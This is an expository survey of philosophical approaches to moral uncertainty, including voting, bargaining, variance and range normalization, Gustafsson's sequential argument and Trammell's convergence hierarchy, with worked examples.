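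A related problem is that splitting one option into two identical ones can change the winner. In a trolley case from MacAskill and colleagues, flicking a switch wins when it is listed as one option, but doing nothing wins when flicking it left and flicking it right are listed separately. To fix this, they give every option a size, with all the sizes adding up to 1, and score each option by the total size of the options below and above it instead of their number. The two ways of flicking the switch divide the original option's size between them, so the scores stay the same.

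Sizes don't fully solve the problem with A−, because A− isn't identical to A. If A and A− divide A's original third equally, A scores 0.10 and C scores 0.07, so A still wins. C wins only if A−'s size is below about 0.13, and it's unclear what should determine that size. The agent could instead count over every conceivable option, so that the menu would make no difference. But it would then need to know where treating the sick ranks among all possible acts.

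Using the gaps within each function doesn't avoid the difficulty by itself. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about combining utility functions, states that if a method of rescaling and adding them respects unanimous preferences, it must either have a dictator or violate independence. The post counts the main bargaining solutions among these methods.

### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a model that he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly, but might give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would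 concede every other issue to get that.

Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to make a deal. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the parliament always chooses the option with the most votes, so the agent never has to randomize. Newberry and Ord prefer a real lottery with those chances, which they call proportional chances voting.

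In the health budget, if the delegates don't negotiate, 45% vote for A and 55% for C. But T1 and T2 both prefer B to that lottery, so their delegates could agree to support B. T3's delegates would still vote for C.

| Result of the vote | Expected value on T1 | On T2 | On T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: 45% A, 55% C | 4.5 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Deal: 80% B, 20% C | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 |

So a parliament can find the compromise that a Borda count can't. In Bostrom's version, the agent simply chooses B because it has the most votes.

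The deal is fragile. If T2's delegates voted for C while T1's delegates still voted for B, T2's expected value would rise to 8.2. T1's delegates would have a similar reason to go back to A. So whether the agent chooses B depends on whether the imaginary delegates can make binding promises. Bostrom described the model as a metaphor that leaves a good deal open, and it does not settle this question.

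### The Nash solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea precise by dropping the vote and keeping the bargaining. They use a weighted version of a solution that John Nash gave for bargaining between people. It needs a *disagreement point*, which assigns each theory a value $d_i$ that it would get if the parties reached no agreement. Among the options and lotteries that are at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory, the agent chooses the one that maximizes

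$$\prod_i \big(V_i(x)-d_i\big)^{p_i}.$$

Each factor is a theory's gain over disagreement, raised to the power of the theory's credence. Changing a theory's unit or zero point doesn't affect the choice. If we replace $V_i$ with $a_iV_i+b_i$, and $d_i$ with $a_id_i+b_i$, the constants $b_i$ cancel and every option's product is multiplied by the same number, $\prod_i a_i^{p_i}$. Splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't affect the choice either, because $g^{0.225}\times g^{0.225}=g^{0.45}$, whereas under My Favourite Theory it can.

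The trouble is that there is no fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. One is the worst value available on each theory. Another is the "random dictator", a lottery in which each theory gets its favorite option with a probability equal to its credence. A third is something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. In the health budget, the choice of disagreement point settles the result:

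| Disagreement point | $d$ on T1, T2, T3 | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst option on each function | 0, 0, 0 | B with probability 0.66, C with 0.34 |
| Random dictator | 4.5, 5.5, 16.5 | A with probability 0.45, C with 0.55 |
| Existing policy, if that is A | 10, 0, 0 | A |

In the second row, any lottery that does better than the random dictator on one function does worse on another, so there is nothing to bargain over. In the third row, bargaining rules out any change that is worse by T1. An agent that couldn't choose an exchange rate now can't choose a disagreement point, which seems about as hard.

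Bargaining works better when several issues are decided together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Package | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
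|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless support | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless support | −10 | 10 |

Each theory cares far more about one issue than the other, so they can trade. With the worst values on the undominated packages as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund the extinction work. A vote on each issue separately would miss this trade. (A Borda count over all four packages would find it, but ranks register only which issue matters more on a theory, not how much more.)

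If Jenny takes the two issues separately, though, the Nash approach also misses the trade. Under it, she would flip a fair coin for each issue, which gives an expected value of 0 on both theories instead of 9. Nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime together, so any usable rule has to work on small groups of decisions, and the result here depends on how one groups them. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem as long as every theory treats the issues as separable.

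Another complaint is that the Nash solution doesn't favor compromise over a lottery. Suppose a donor is uncertain whether to support a charity for poor people or one for animals, and each theory values its cause in proportion to the money it gets. With the worst values as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to split the money in proportion to credence, which many donors find attractive. But giving the whole sum to one charity by lottery with the same odds satisfies it equally well, because the solution depends on how evenly expected gains are spread over theories, and the lottery spreads them just as evenly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

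The Nash solution resists fanaticism fairly well. In the version of the health budget example where T3 has a credence of 0.01 and gives C a value of 3,000, the Nash solution with the worst values as the disagreement point gives C a probability of about 7% and B the rest. Raising the 3,000 to 3 million hardly changes this. But a different disagreement point can let a fanatical theory determine the choice. Suppose a theory with 99% credence gives 10 to one option, 0 to another and −1,000 to disagreement. A theory with 1% credence favors the second option and ranks disagreement as exactly as bad as the first. The Nash solution then selects the second option with certainty, because disagreement is so bad according to the 99% theory that its bargaining position is very weak.

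In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than maximizing expected choiceworthiness after rescaling the value functions to an equal spread. By the time they published their paper in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they considered it an open question which was better.

### Dividing resources by credence

Some later proposals give each theory a share of the agent's resources instead of a share of the votes. In *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), imaginary representatives of the theories receive resources in proportion to the agent's credence in each theory, then bargain over how to use them. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts with the example of a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that favors global health charities and 40% in one that favors charities for future generations. The theories agree about everything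 else in her life. Plausibly, she should give 60% of her earnings to the first cause and 40% to the second. The funder Open Philanthropy has described a similar practice, which it calls worldview diversification.

This approach answers the complaint about lotteries. Neither of the donor's two theories is risk-loving, so under each, a sure 60% or 40% of the money is at least as good as the same chance of all of it. Ownership also provides something close to a disagreement point, because a representative who refuses every deal can still spend their own share.

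In the health budget, T1's share would pay for treatment and the other 55% for prevention. If an option's value is proportional to the money spent on it, T1 and T2 would again both gain by pooling their 80% and spending it on the mix. They would need an enforceable contract, which fits more naturally into a system of property than into a secret ballot.

Dividing resources among theories works less well when a decision can't be divided. Julia can't give a theory 35% of the decision whether to convict a defendant, and Jenny can't give each theory half of the decision whether to kill someone. Each theory could instead get rights over whole decisions, but then somebody has to settle how many other decisions count as much as one about killing.

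## Normalizing value functions by range or variance

An agent that can't discover the exchange rates between its value functions could set them by a fixed rule. *Normalization* rescales every function so that some statistic of its values, such as the gap between the best and worst options, is the same for all of them. The agent then picks the option with the highest average rescaled value, weighted by its credences. The usual rationale is that two functions with equal credence should have equal influence over what the agent does. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) calls this the principle of *equal say*.

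Each rescaled function has the form

$$\hat V_i(x)=\frac{V_i(x)-m_i}{s_i},$$

and the score of option $x$ is $\sum_i p_i\hat V_i(x)$. The constant $m_i$ can't affect which option comes first, so the methods really differ only in the divisor $s_i$. Writing $\mu_i$ for the mean of $V_i$ over the $n$ options, the main candidates are:

- range: $s_i=\max_x V_i(x)-\min_x V_i(x)$
- max-mean: $s_i=\max_x V_i(x)-\mu_i$
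- mean-min: $s_i=\mu_i-\min_x V_i(x)$
- variance: $s_i=\sigma_i=\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_x\big(V_i(x)-\mu_i\big)^2}$

(Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ gives every function a variance of 1. Engineers apply the same rescaling to scores from human raters, and to the reward functions of agents that learn several at once.)

Lockhart proposed the range method for moral uncertainty. Sepielli mentioned the max-mean method, and the economist Amartya Sen had mentioned an equivalent of the mean-min method when writing about comparisons between people. Both wanted to show that equalizing the range is arbitrary.

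For the health budget, the four methods give these scores, with $m_i$ set to the minimum for the range method and to the mean for the others:

| Method | Divisors for T1, T2, T3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10, 10, 30 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Max-mean | 4, 4.67, 19.33 | −0.06 | 0.19 | −0.13 |
| Mean-min | 6, 5.33, 10.67 | −0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Variance | 4.32, 4.11, 13.70 | −0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

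Under the range method, B scores $0.45\times0.8+0.35\times0.6+0.20\times0.07$. Multiplying T3's row by a million would multiply its divisor by the same amount, so the choice of unit no longer matters. Range and variance both select the mix, but mean-min selects prevention. Sen and Sepielli's complaint therefore matters in practice, because someone has to explain why one statistic is better than another.

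### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues try to answer the complaint by asking which method gives theories equal say. In one of their examples, one theory gives 0 to nine options and −100 to a tenth, and another gives 0 to the same nine and +100 to the tenth. The theories are mirror images, so it would be odd to give one of them more weight. Yet the max-mean divisor is 10 for the first theory and 90 for the second, which makes every difference on the first theory count nine times as much. Mean-min has the opposite bias, which is why it favors T3, on which two options are close to the bottom and one is far above them.

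The range method treats mirror images alike but gives bad results in other cases. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that sorts all acts into permissible and forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories' ranges are set equal, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best utilitarian outcome to the worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that she should then tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

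Variance does better here because it depends on all the options. If there are 100 options, the absolutist theory might give 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The utilitarian theory might give 50 to one option, −50 to another and about 0 to the rest, so its range is 100 but its standard deviation is only 7.1. Equalizing the ranges makes a forbidden act as bad as losing 100 utilitarian units. Equalizing the variances reduces that to about 14, which is better but still a lot when almost all the options are within a fraction of a unit of each other.

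Two other measures of spread pass these tests: the average distance from the median option, and the average absolute difference between two options. With only three options, as in the health budget, both are fixed multiples of the range and so give the same ranking. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two formal arguments to distinguish these measures from variance.

The first is geometric. A function over $n$ options is a list of $n$ numbers, which we can treat as a point in $n$-dimensional space. A function that gives every option the same value has no influence on the decision, and all such functions lie along one line. It's natural to measure a function's influence by its distance from that line. The nearest point on the line gives every option the function's mean value, so the distance is

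$$\sqrt{\sum_x\big(V_i(x)-\mu_i\big)^2}=\sqrt n\,\sigma_i .$$

Since $n$ is the same for every function, equal distances mean equal variances.

This assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, equal distance means an equal average deviation from the median. If we use only the largest coordinate difference, equal distance means an equal range. Straight-line distance has the advantage of treating all directions in the space alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that this doesn't settle which distance to use and that the choice may come down to mathematical taste.

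Their second argument borrows the idea of voting power, the probability that one person's vote changes the result of an election. Assume we know nothing about how the agent's credence will be spread over the possible value functions, and add a tiny amount of credence in function $V$. How much does this improve the agent's choice, by the standard of $V$? For any two options $x$ and $y$, the probability that the extra credence reverses their order is proportional to the gap $|V(x)-V(y)|$. A reversal in the direction $V$ favors gains that same gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average of the squared gap over all pairs of options is

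$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{x,y}\big(V(x)-V(y)\big)^2=2\sigma^2 .$$

So the expected gains are equal when the variances are equal. If we count only the probability of changing the decision, and not how much the change is worth, then instead of the variance, the quantity to equalize is the average absolute difference.

So variance normalization is the only method that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is the best statistical method. But the second argument is not fully independent of the method, because it compares gains across theories in units that the normalization has set. It shows that variance normalization is consistent by its own standard of equality, but doesn't quite show that no theory is disadvantaged.

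Equal say may also be the wrong goal. Theories can't be treated unfairly as people can, and if little is at stake on a theory, an accurate comparison should reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to how theories actually compare. They think it is more clearly relevant to stopping high-stakes theories from taking over and to reaching a decision when no true comparison exists. It does stop high-stakes theories from taking over. In the version of the health budget where T3 has a credence of 0.01 and gives C a value of 3,000, equalizing the range gives B 0.68, C 0.55 and A 0.45. Raising the 3,000 to 3 million makes practically no difference.

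### Armstrong's axioms

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the same problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, was less convinced. In the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because they found no method that was clearly better than the others in every way.

A companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, sets out axioms for combining utility functions. Its options are *policies*, which are complete plans for what to do after each possible observation. *Symmetry* requires that relabeling the policies makes no difference. All the methods above satisfy this when they count every policy equally. They disagree about three further requirements:

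- *Reflection*: turning a function upside down should turn its normalized version upside down and change nothing else.
- *Indifference to clones*: adding a policy that every function values exactly like an existing one shouldn't affect the scale.
- *Irrelevance*: if two possible situations differ only in a detail that no function cares about, the agent should be able to treat them as one.

| Method | Reflection | Clones | Irrelevance |
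|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes |
| Max-mean | no | no | yes |
| Mean-min | no | no | yes |
| Average absolute difference | yes | no | no |
| Variance | yes | no | no |

Variance fails the last test because it changes when an irrelevant observation increases the number of possible policies. Suppose an agent might face a certain situation with probability $q$, and the values of its possible actions there have variance $v$. The situation contributes $q^2v$ to the variance over all policies. Now suppose the agent will also notice whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue. It can plan a different action for each color, so the situation splits into two, each with probability $q/2$, which together contribute $2(q/2)^2v=q^2v/2$. The contribution has halved, even though the star's color is irrelevant to the values. Value functions that depend mostly on this situation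 lose a larger share of their variance than others do, so normalization then inflates them more. The range doesn't change, since $q/2+q/2=q$.

Armstrong considers this a big worry, because an agent then can't safely leave irrelevant facts out of its model. The range method, which Armstrong calls the "dumbest" of them, satisfies every requirement in the table. Armstrong still has a conceptual objection to it, since it's unclear why the worst possible outcome should set the scale, and using it might leave the agent open to extortion. Armstrong finds max-mean the most intuitively appealing method. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, another forum post, interprets the max-mean divisor as the price one would pay to make the decision oneself instead of leaving it to chance.

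Max-mean, though, depends on how one counts the options, because the count determines the odds of a random choice. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong replaces the random choice with the random dictator, a lottery that picks each function's favorite option with probability equal to the agent's credence in that function. The same lottery can serve as a disagreement point in bargaining. Each function is divided by the gap between its best value and its expected value under the lottery. In the health budget, the divisors are 5.5, 4.5 and 13.5, and C wins with 1.22, against 1.15 for B and 0.82 for A.

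Cloned options don't affect this method, but it has a fault that Armstrong calls double counting. T2 and T3 rank the same option highest, so the lottery scores well under both. This shrinks their divisors and increases their weights, on top of the credence they already have. Armstrong found no fix that didn't create jumps elsewhere.

### Which options count

In the health budget example, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option is recommended. Suppose the new option, W, wastes the whole budget and is worth −10 on all three functions. Adding it doubles the ranges of T1 and T2 from 10 to 20 but increases T3's only from 30 to 40, so T3 gains weight relative to the others. The range method then switches from B to C, with scores of 0.775 for C and 0.745 for B. Variance normalization also switches from B to C, with scores of 0.61 for C and 0.50 for B.

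A reader commenting on the companion post objects to the symmetry axiom because outcomes differ in how achievable they are, and one shouldn't be able to rig the result by including impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to only one of the theories.

Copies cause trouble too, except for the range method. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories with equal variance:

| | First theory | Second theory |
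|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 18 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Option 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Option 4 | 0 | 22 |

Both theories' value functions have a variance of 54. If the agent notices two equivalent ways of carrying out option 4 and counts them as separate options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory's values have to be scaled down relative to the first's. With a credence of 0.39 in the first theory and 0.61 in the second, this changes the best choice from option 4 to option 1.

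They solve this by weighting the variance by the same option sizes that they use for the Borda Rule, so that splitting option 4 changes nothing. This weighting also lets the method handle some theories that lack a best or worst option, for which the range is undefined. For example, if there are infinitely many options worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the variance is 2.

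Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest setting the options' sizes by the agent's fundamental prior, meaning the credences it would have in each option before any evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that there is any principled basis for choosing sizes. Gustafsson adds that sizes solve only part of the problem. They help when one option turns out to be two, but not when the agent acquires a second option just as good as one it already had, because the two together are larger than the original.

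It also matters whether the agent normalizes over the options in front of it (a *narrow* method) or over every decision it might face (a *broad* method). MacAskill and Ord prefer broad methods in their paper with Cotton-Barratt, but in their book with Bykvist they prefer narrow ones, though not confidently. The book's main practical objection to broad methods is that they are very hard to apply, as with the Borda Rule. The paper acknowledges this, but its stated aim is to find a standard of correct choice rather than a procedure that people could follow.

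Narrow methods have a serious defect when there are only two options. Normalization then makes the gap between the better and the worse option the same size for every value function. The choice depends only on the credences, so the agent picks whichever option is more likely to be right. The manager in the hiring case would therefore go through the same cycle as under My Favourite Option.

This also gives a lot of influence to functions for which little is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who has 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who can slightly benefit a human being by doing massive harm to these animals. Under a narrow method, the agent should do so. A function's influence can also change abruptly. A function with a credence of 0.51 has no influence if it is exactly indifferent between two options, but it determines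 the choice if it gives one of them an extra millionth of a unit.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that they recommend variance normalization only for theories that can't be compared, and that for such theories there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one than on another. This resolves the animal case if the two views in it share a unit of welfare, because the agent should then use that unit. But even if two theories are incomparable, each can still imply that one decision matters a thousand times as much as another. A narrow method discards this information, even though the information doesn't depend on comparing theories.

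The results of broad methods depend on when the agent sets the scale. A comment under Armstrong's post on the random dictator describes an agent that normalizes while unsure how big the universe is. If the universe turns out to be much bigger than expected, the agent will put almost all its effort into total utilitarianism, and if it turns out to be much smaller, almost none. Normalizing again after each discovery would avoid this, but it would also change the exchange rate between the value functions each time.

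### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson's sequential argument exploits what narrow methods discard. An agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, P and Q. It knows that somebody has just published a compelling new argument for one of them, but not which. Reading the argument will raise its credence in the favored theory to $1/2+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/4. The decision it faces afterwards depends on what it learns. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the tree is:

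```
start
 ├─ 1/2: argument favors P → node a (credence 0.6 in P, 0.4 in Q)
 │        ├─ up:    5 on P, 1 on Q
 │        └─ down:  4 on P, 4 on Q
 └─ 1/2: argument favors Q → node b (credence 0.4 in P, 0.6 in Q)
          ├─ up:    1 on P, 5 on Q
          └─ down:  4 on P, 4 on Q
```

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent follows P at node a and Q at node b, so it goes up at both nodes. It also goes up at both under My Favourite Option. The Borda Rule and the narrow versions of range and variance normalization give the same result, because each node has only two options.

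Now consider how good this plan is from the start, supposing that P is true. The agent is more likely to read an argument for P if P is true:

$$P(\text{a}\mid P)=\frac{P(P\mid \text{a})\,P(\text{a})}{P(P)}=\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.5}=0.6 .$$

Always going up is therefore worth $0.6\times5+0.4\times1=3.4$ on P, or $3+4\varepsilon$ in general. Always going down is worth 4. By symmetry, the numbers for Q are the same.

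| Plan | Expected value on P | On Q |
|---|---|---|
| Up at both nodes | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Down at both nodes | 4 | 4 |
| Up at a, down at b | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down at a, up at b | 2.8 | 4.6 |

The agent knows before it starts that its plan is worse than always going down, whichever theory is true. We can see this without comparing P with Q, because each comparison stays within one column. The argument is therefore much harder to dismiss than the complaint that My Favourite Theory ignores stakes, which does require comparing the two theories.

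In Gustafsson's second version, a separate random event determines which of two decisions the agent faces after reading the argument. This removes a feature of the first version that might seem contrived, which is that the news about ethics determines the decision. Both decisions include a safe option worth 6 on each theory. In one decision the alternative is worth 7 on P and 1 on Q, and in the other it is worth 1 on P and 7 on Q. The same rules tell the agent to take the alternative whenever it is worth 7 on the theory the agent now favors. On each theory this plan is worth $5+3\varepsilon$, or 5.3 with the numbers above, while always taking the safe option is worth 6.

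A defender of these rules could have the agent choose a plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Neither theory ranks going up at both nodes as the best plan, so a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory wouldn't adopt it. But a resolute agent would have to ignore the new argument when it arrived. Gustafsson also sees no reason why a plan should have authority just because the agent made it at a particular time.

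A related reply keeps the Borda Rule or range normalization but applies it to all four plans in the table. Always going down then wins. Under the Borda Rule, it gets 2 points from each theory, and no other plan averages more than 1.5. The drawback is that the right choice at node a depends on the options at node b, which the agent can no longer reach.

Someone might also object to using 0.6, because the truth of P doesn't cause the argument for P to appear. Perhaps the agent should instead use the plain probability of 1/2 when it evaluates a plan on the supposition that P is true. The rules would still fail here, because going up twice would be worth only 3. The change would also make the standard less plausible, since Gustafsson gives a case with comparable theories in which the revised standard would reject maximizing expected value even though maximizing seems right.

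The more promising reply is to normalize broadly. A broad method sets one exchange rate for all decisions, and any fixed rate blocks the argument. Let one unit of P count for $w$ units of Q. Going up at node a requires $0.6w>0.4\times3$, so $w$ must be above 2. Going up at node b requires $0.6>0.4\times3w$, so $w$ must be below 1/2, and no fixed rate meets both conditions. But for broad variance normalization, the agent needs sizes for all possible options. If these sizes are its current credences about which options it will have, they change as it learns, and Gustafsson thinks the old problem comes back. If they come from its fundamental prior, what it ought to do today depends on credences it had before it knew anything, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

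The calculation with $w$ works just as well with an arbitrary rate. Gustafsson doubts that any rate is non-arbitrary, but suggests that maximizing expected value with an arbitrary one might still be the best an uncertain agent can do, provided that it never changes the rate. Gustafsson also leaves open the alternative possibility that it is irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory. An agent that accepted this would still need to know which theory to be certain of.

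## Uncertainty about the decision rule itself

In the original health budget, maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects C, My Favourite Theory selects A and variance normalization selects B. An agent that finds all three rules plausible needs another rule to choose among them. It may be unsure about that rule too, and then about how to resolve that doubt, which leads to a *regress* with no obvious end.

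Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, describes someone caught in it. She has four options, J, K, L and M. J is the right one, but she mistakenly thinks it would be horrible. She judges the others by three moral theories, on which a negative number means that an option is wrong:

| Option | Theory X (credence 0.5) | Theory Y (0.1) | Theory Z (0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
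|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| L | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| M | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

She reads Lockhart, who recommends the option most likely to be permissible, which is K. Then she reads Andrew Sepielli, who recommends maximizing expected moral value, which favors M. Unable to decide who is right, she adopts a new rule of avoiding any option that either would rank last. That leaves L, which neither would choose. She has no more reason to be certain of this rule than of theirs.

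Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, turns the worry into an argument against *internalism*, the view that a norm applies to an agent only if the agent has enough confidence in it or in what it prescribes. The argument is about an agent that can do any amount of reasoning for free but has no special insight into which norms are true. It has three main premises:

1. The agent may choose an option only if some true norm permits that option and applies to the agent.
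2. If internalism is true, a norm that permits the option doesn't apply to an agent with any credence in a rival norm of the same order that forbids it, unless a true higher-order norm applies and permits the option despite that doubt.
3. At every order, the agent ought to have at least a little credence in some norm that forbids the option.

It follows that if internalism is true, a reasonable agent may never do anything. Tarsney considers this absurd and concludes that at least one norm applies to everybody, whatever they believe. This conclusion is *externalism*, but the argument doesn't show which norm this is.

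### Externalism about morality

Weatherson, Harman and Hedden give this role to morality itself. On their view, the agent with the health budget should choose A if T1 is true and C if T2 or T3 is true, whatever its credences, so no regress arises.

Weatherson argues that nobody can avoid imposing some standard on people who sincerely reject it. A defender of expected value has to evaluate people who doubt expected value, just as a utilitarian has to evaluate people who doubt utilitarianism. If some standard must apply regardless, Weatherson would rather it concerned what is valuable than how to resolve moral uncertainty. Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, extends the position to belief and also denies that hypocrisy is a vice. (The 2014 paper had allowed that someone who eats meat while almost sure that it's wrong is a hypocrite, and that this reveals a bad character.) According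 to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Weatherson argues that internalism about rational belief is either open to the same objections as radical subjectivism or is a form of externalism after all.

*The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) relies more on cases. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he should, but he has been listening to a speaker who thinks teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he gives that view 10% credence. The speaker doesn't dispute any of Bob's factual beliefs. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, maximizing expected moral value requires Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should keep it, and that his daughter could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

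This is partly a problem of fanaticism, since the speaker's view prevails only because it assigns such high stakes. A less fanatical rule could let Bob keep his promise. Sepielli replies in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* that one can take moral uncertainty into account without accepting the implausible verdicts Harman describes.

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden asks why anyone would want an "ought" that depends on moral doubts. We have three reasons for wanting one that depends on doubts about facts: the facts are often inaccessible, people need guidance they can use, and ignorance of the facts usually excuses them. Hedden suspects that none of these reasons applies to moral doubts. Basic moral truths may be knowable by reflection alone, which would make them accessible in principle. A need for moral guidance is a reason to keep thinking, and wanting to hedge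 is the kind of fetish that Weatherson also criticizes. Even if moral ignorance is an excuse, that doesn't justify a special sense of "ought", since an abusive childhood can also be an excuse and no sense of "ought" depends on how someone was raised.

Hedden admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Its weakest part seems to be the claim about accessibility, since an agent that has to spend a budget this year can't reflect forever.

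Abelard Podgorski has given a more direct objection. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories and can choose a safe option, worth 0 on both, or a risky one with two equally likely outcomes:

| Outcome of the risky option | Value if the first theory is true | Value if the second theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| $o_1$ | 1 | −2 |
| $o_2$ | −2 | 1 |

On either theory, the risky option has an expected value of −0.5. Externalists who ignore moral doubts must therefore recommend the safe option, whichever theory is true. But suppose you also know that $o_1$ will happen if and only if the first theory is true. (Riedener's demon, who knows which value function is correct, could build a button that works like this.) The risky option is then certain to be worth 1, so if you took the safe option, you would be choosing something you correctly believe to be worse. Tarsney considers this objection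 almost decisive, though not everybody agrees.

### Trammell's hierarchy

Philip Trammell asks whether an agent could be uncertain at every order and still reach an answer. If several rules disagree about an option's value, a sensible compromise lies somewhere between the extremes. People may disagree about where, but their proposed compromises cover a smaller range than the original values. Repeating the process might shrink the range to a single number.

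Trammell calls that number the option's *subjective choiceworthiness*, which is how strongly the agent's whole state of mind supports it, including all the agent's doubts. Trammell assumes that this is a cardinal quantity. The other definitions build on it:

- An option's *order-0 value* is its ordinary choiceworthiness, about which the agent may be uncertain.
- An *order-1 rule* takes the probability distribution of order-0 values and gives each option a single number. Maximizing expected value is based on one such rule.
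- An *order-k rule* does the same with the distribution of values from order $k-1$. A *hierarchy* has one rule for each order.
- An option's *order-k value* is the subjective choiceworthiness it would have for an agent with the same uncertainty at lower orders that knew the correct order-$k$ rule.

An agent that doesn't know the correct rule has several candidates for the order-$k$ value, one from each rule it gives some credence. For example, suppose an agent splits its credence evenly between two rules at every order. Under the first, an option's value is its expected value. Under the second, more cautious rule, an option's value is halfway between its expected value and its lowest possible value. The agent is considering a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1.

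At order 1, the gamble is worth $1/2$ by the expected-value rule and $1/4$ by the cautious rule. The agent now has an even chance that the gamble's order-1 value is $1/2$ or $1/4$, so it applies both rules to those numbers. Their average is $3/8$, and halfway from there to the lower number is $5/16$. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Order | Expected-value rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
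| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 11/32 | 21/64 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 43/128 | 85/256 | 1/256 |

If $e_k$ and $c_k$ are the two values at order $k$, then

$$e_{k+1}=\tfrac12e_k+\tfrac12c_k,\qquad c_{k+1}=\tfrac14e_k+\tfrac34c_k .$$

The gap falls to a quarter of its size at each step, while $e_k+2c_k$ always equals 1. In the limit the two values are the same, so both must be $1/3$. (The agent gets no new evidence at any point, so this is not the kind of convergence that comes from learning.)

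Suppose the agent also has an alternative that is certain to be worth $1/3$. At every finite order, the gamble is better than this alternative by the expected-value rule and worse by the cautious one, but in the limit the two options are equal. Sepielli had hoped that each step up the hierarchy would eliminate at least one option, but Trammell's example shows that a step may eliminate none. If the alternative were worth 0.34 instead, the agent could stop at order 4, where the gamble is worth less than 0.34 by both rules.

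### The convergence theorems

Trammell's first theorem uses four conditions. The first two apply to the rules in which the agent has credence:

- *Completeness*: the rule gives every option a value, whatever the distribution of values at the order below.
- *Continuity*: small changes in the values at the order below cause only small changes in the rule's results. (The rule may still respond abruptly to changes in credence.)

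The agent must also accept two principles:

- *The Dominance Principle*: if all the candidates for an option's order-$k$ value are at least $x$, and some are greater, its subjective choiceworthiness is greater than $x$. Likewise, if all of them are at most $x$ and some are less, it is less than $x$.
- *The Analog Principle*: the correct rule is the same at every order.

If the agent has credence in only finitely many rules and all four conditions hold, then every option in a finite set has a well-defined subjective choiceworthiness (Theorem 1).

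To see why, let $m_k$ and $M_k$ be the lowest and highest candidates for an option's order-$k$ value. If they differ, the Dominance Principle requires every candidate at the next order to be strictly between them, so

$$m_k<m_{k+1}\le M_{k+1}<M_k .$$

The lower ends keep rising and the upper ends keep falling, and neither can pass the other, so they approach limits $m$ and $M$. The remaining step is to show that $m = M$.

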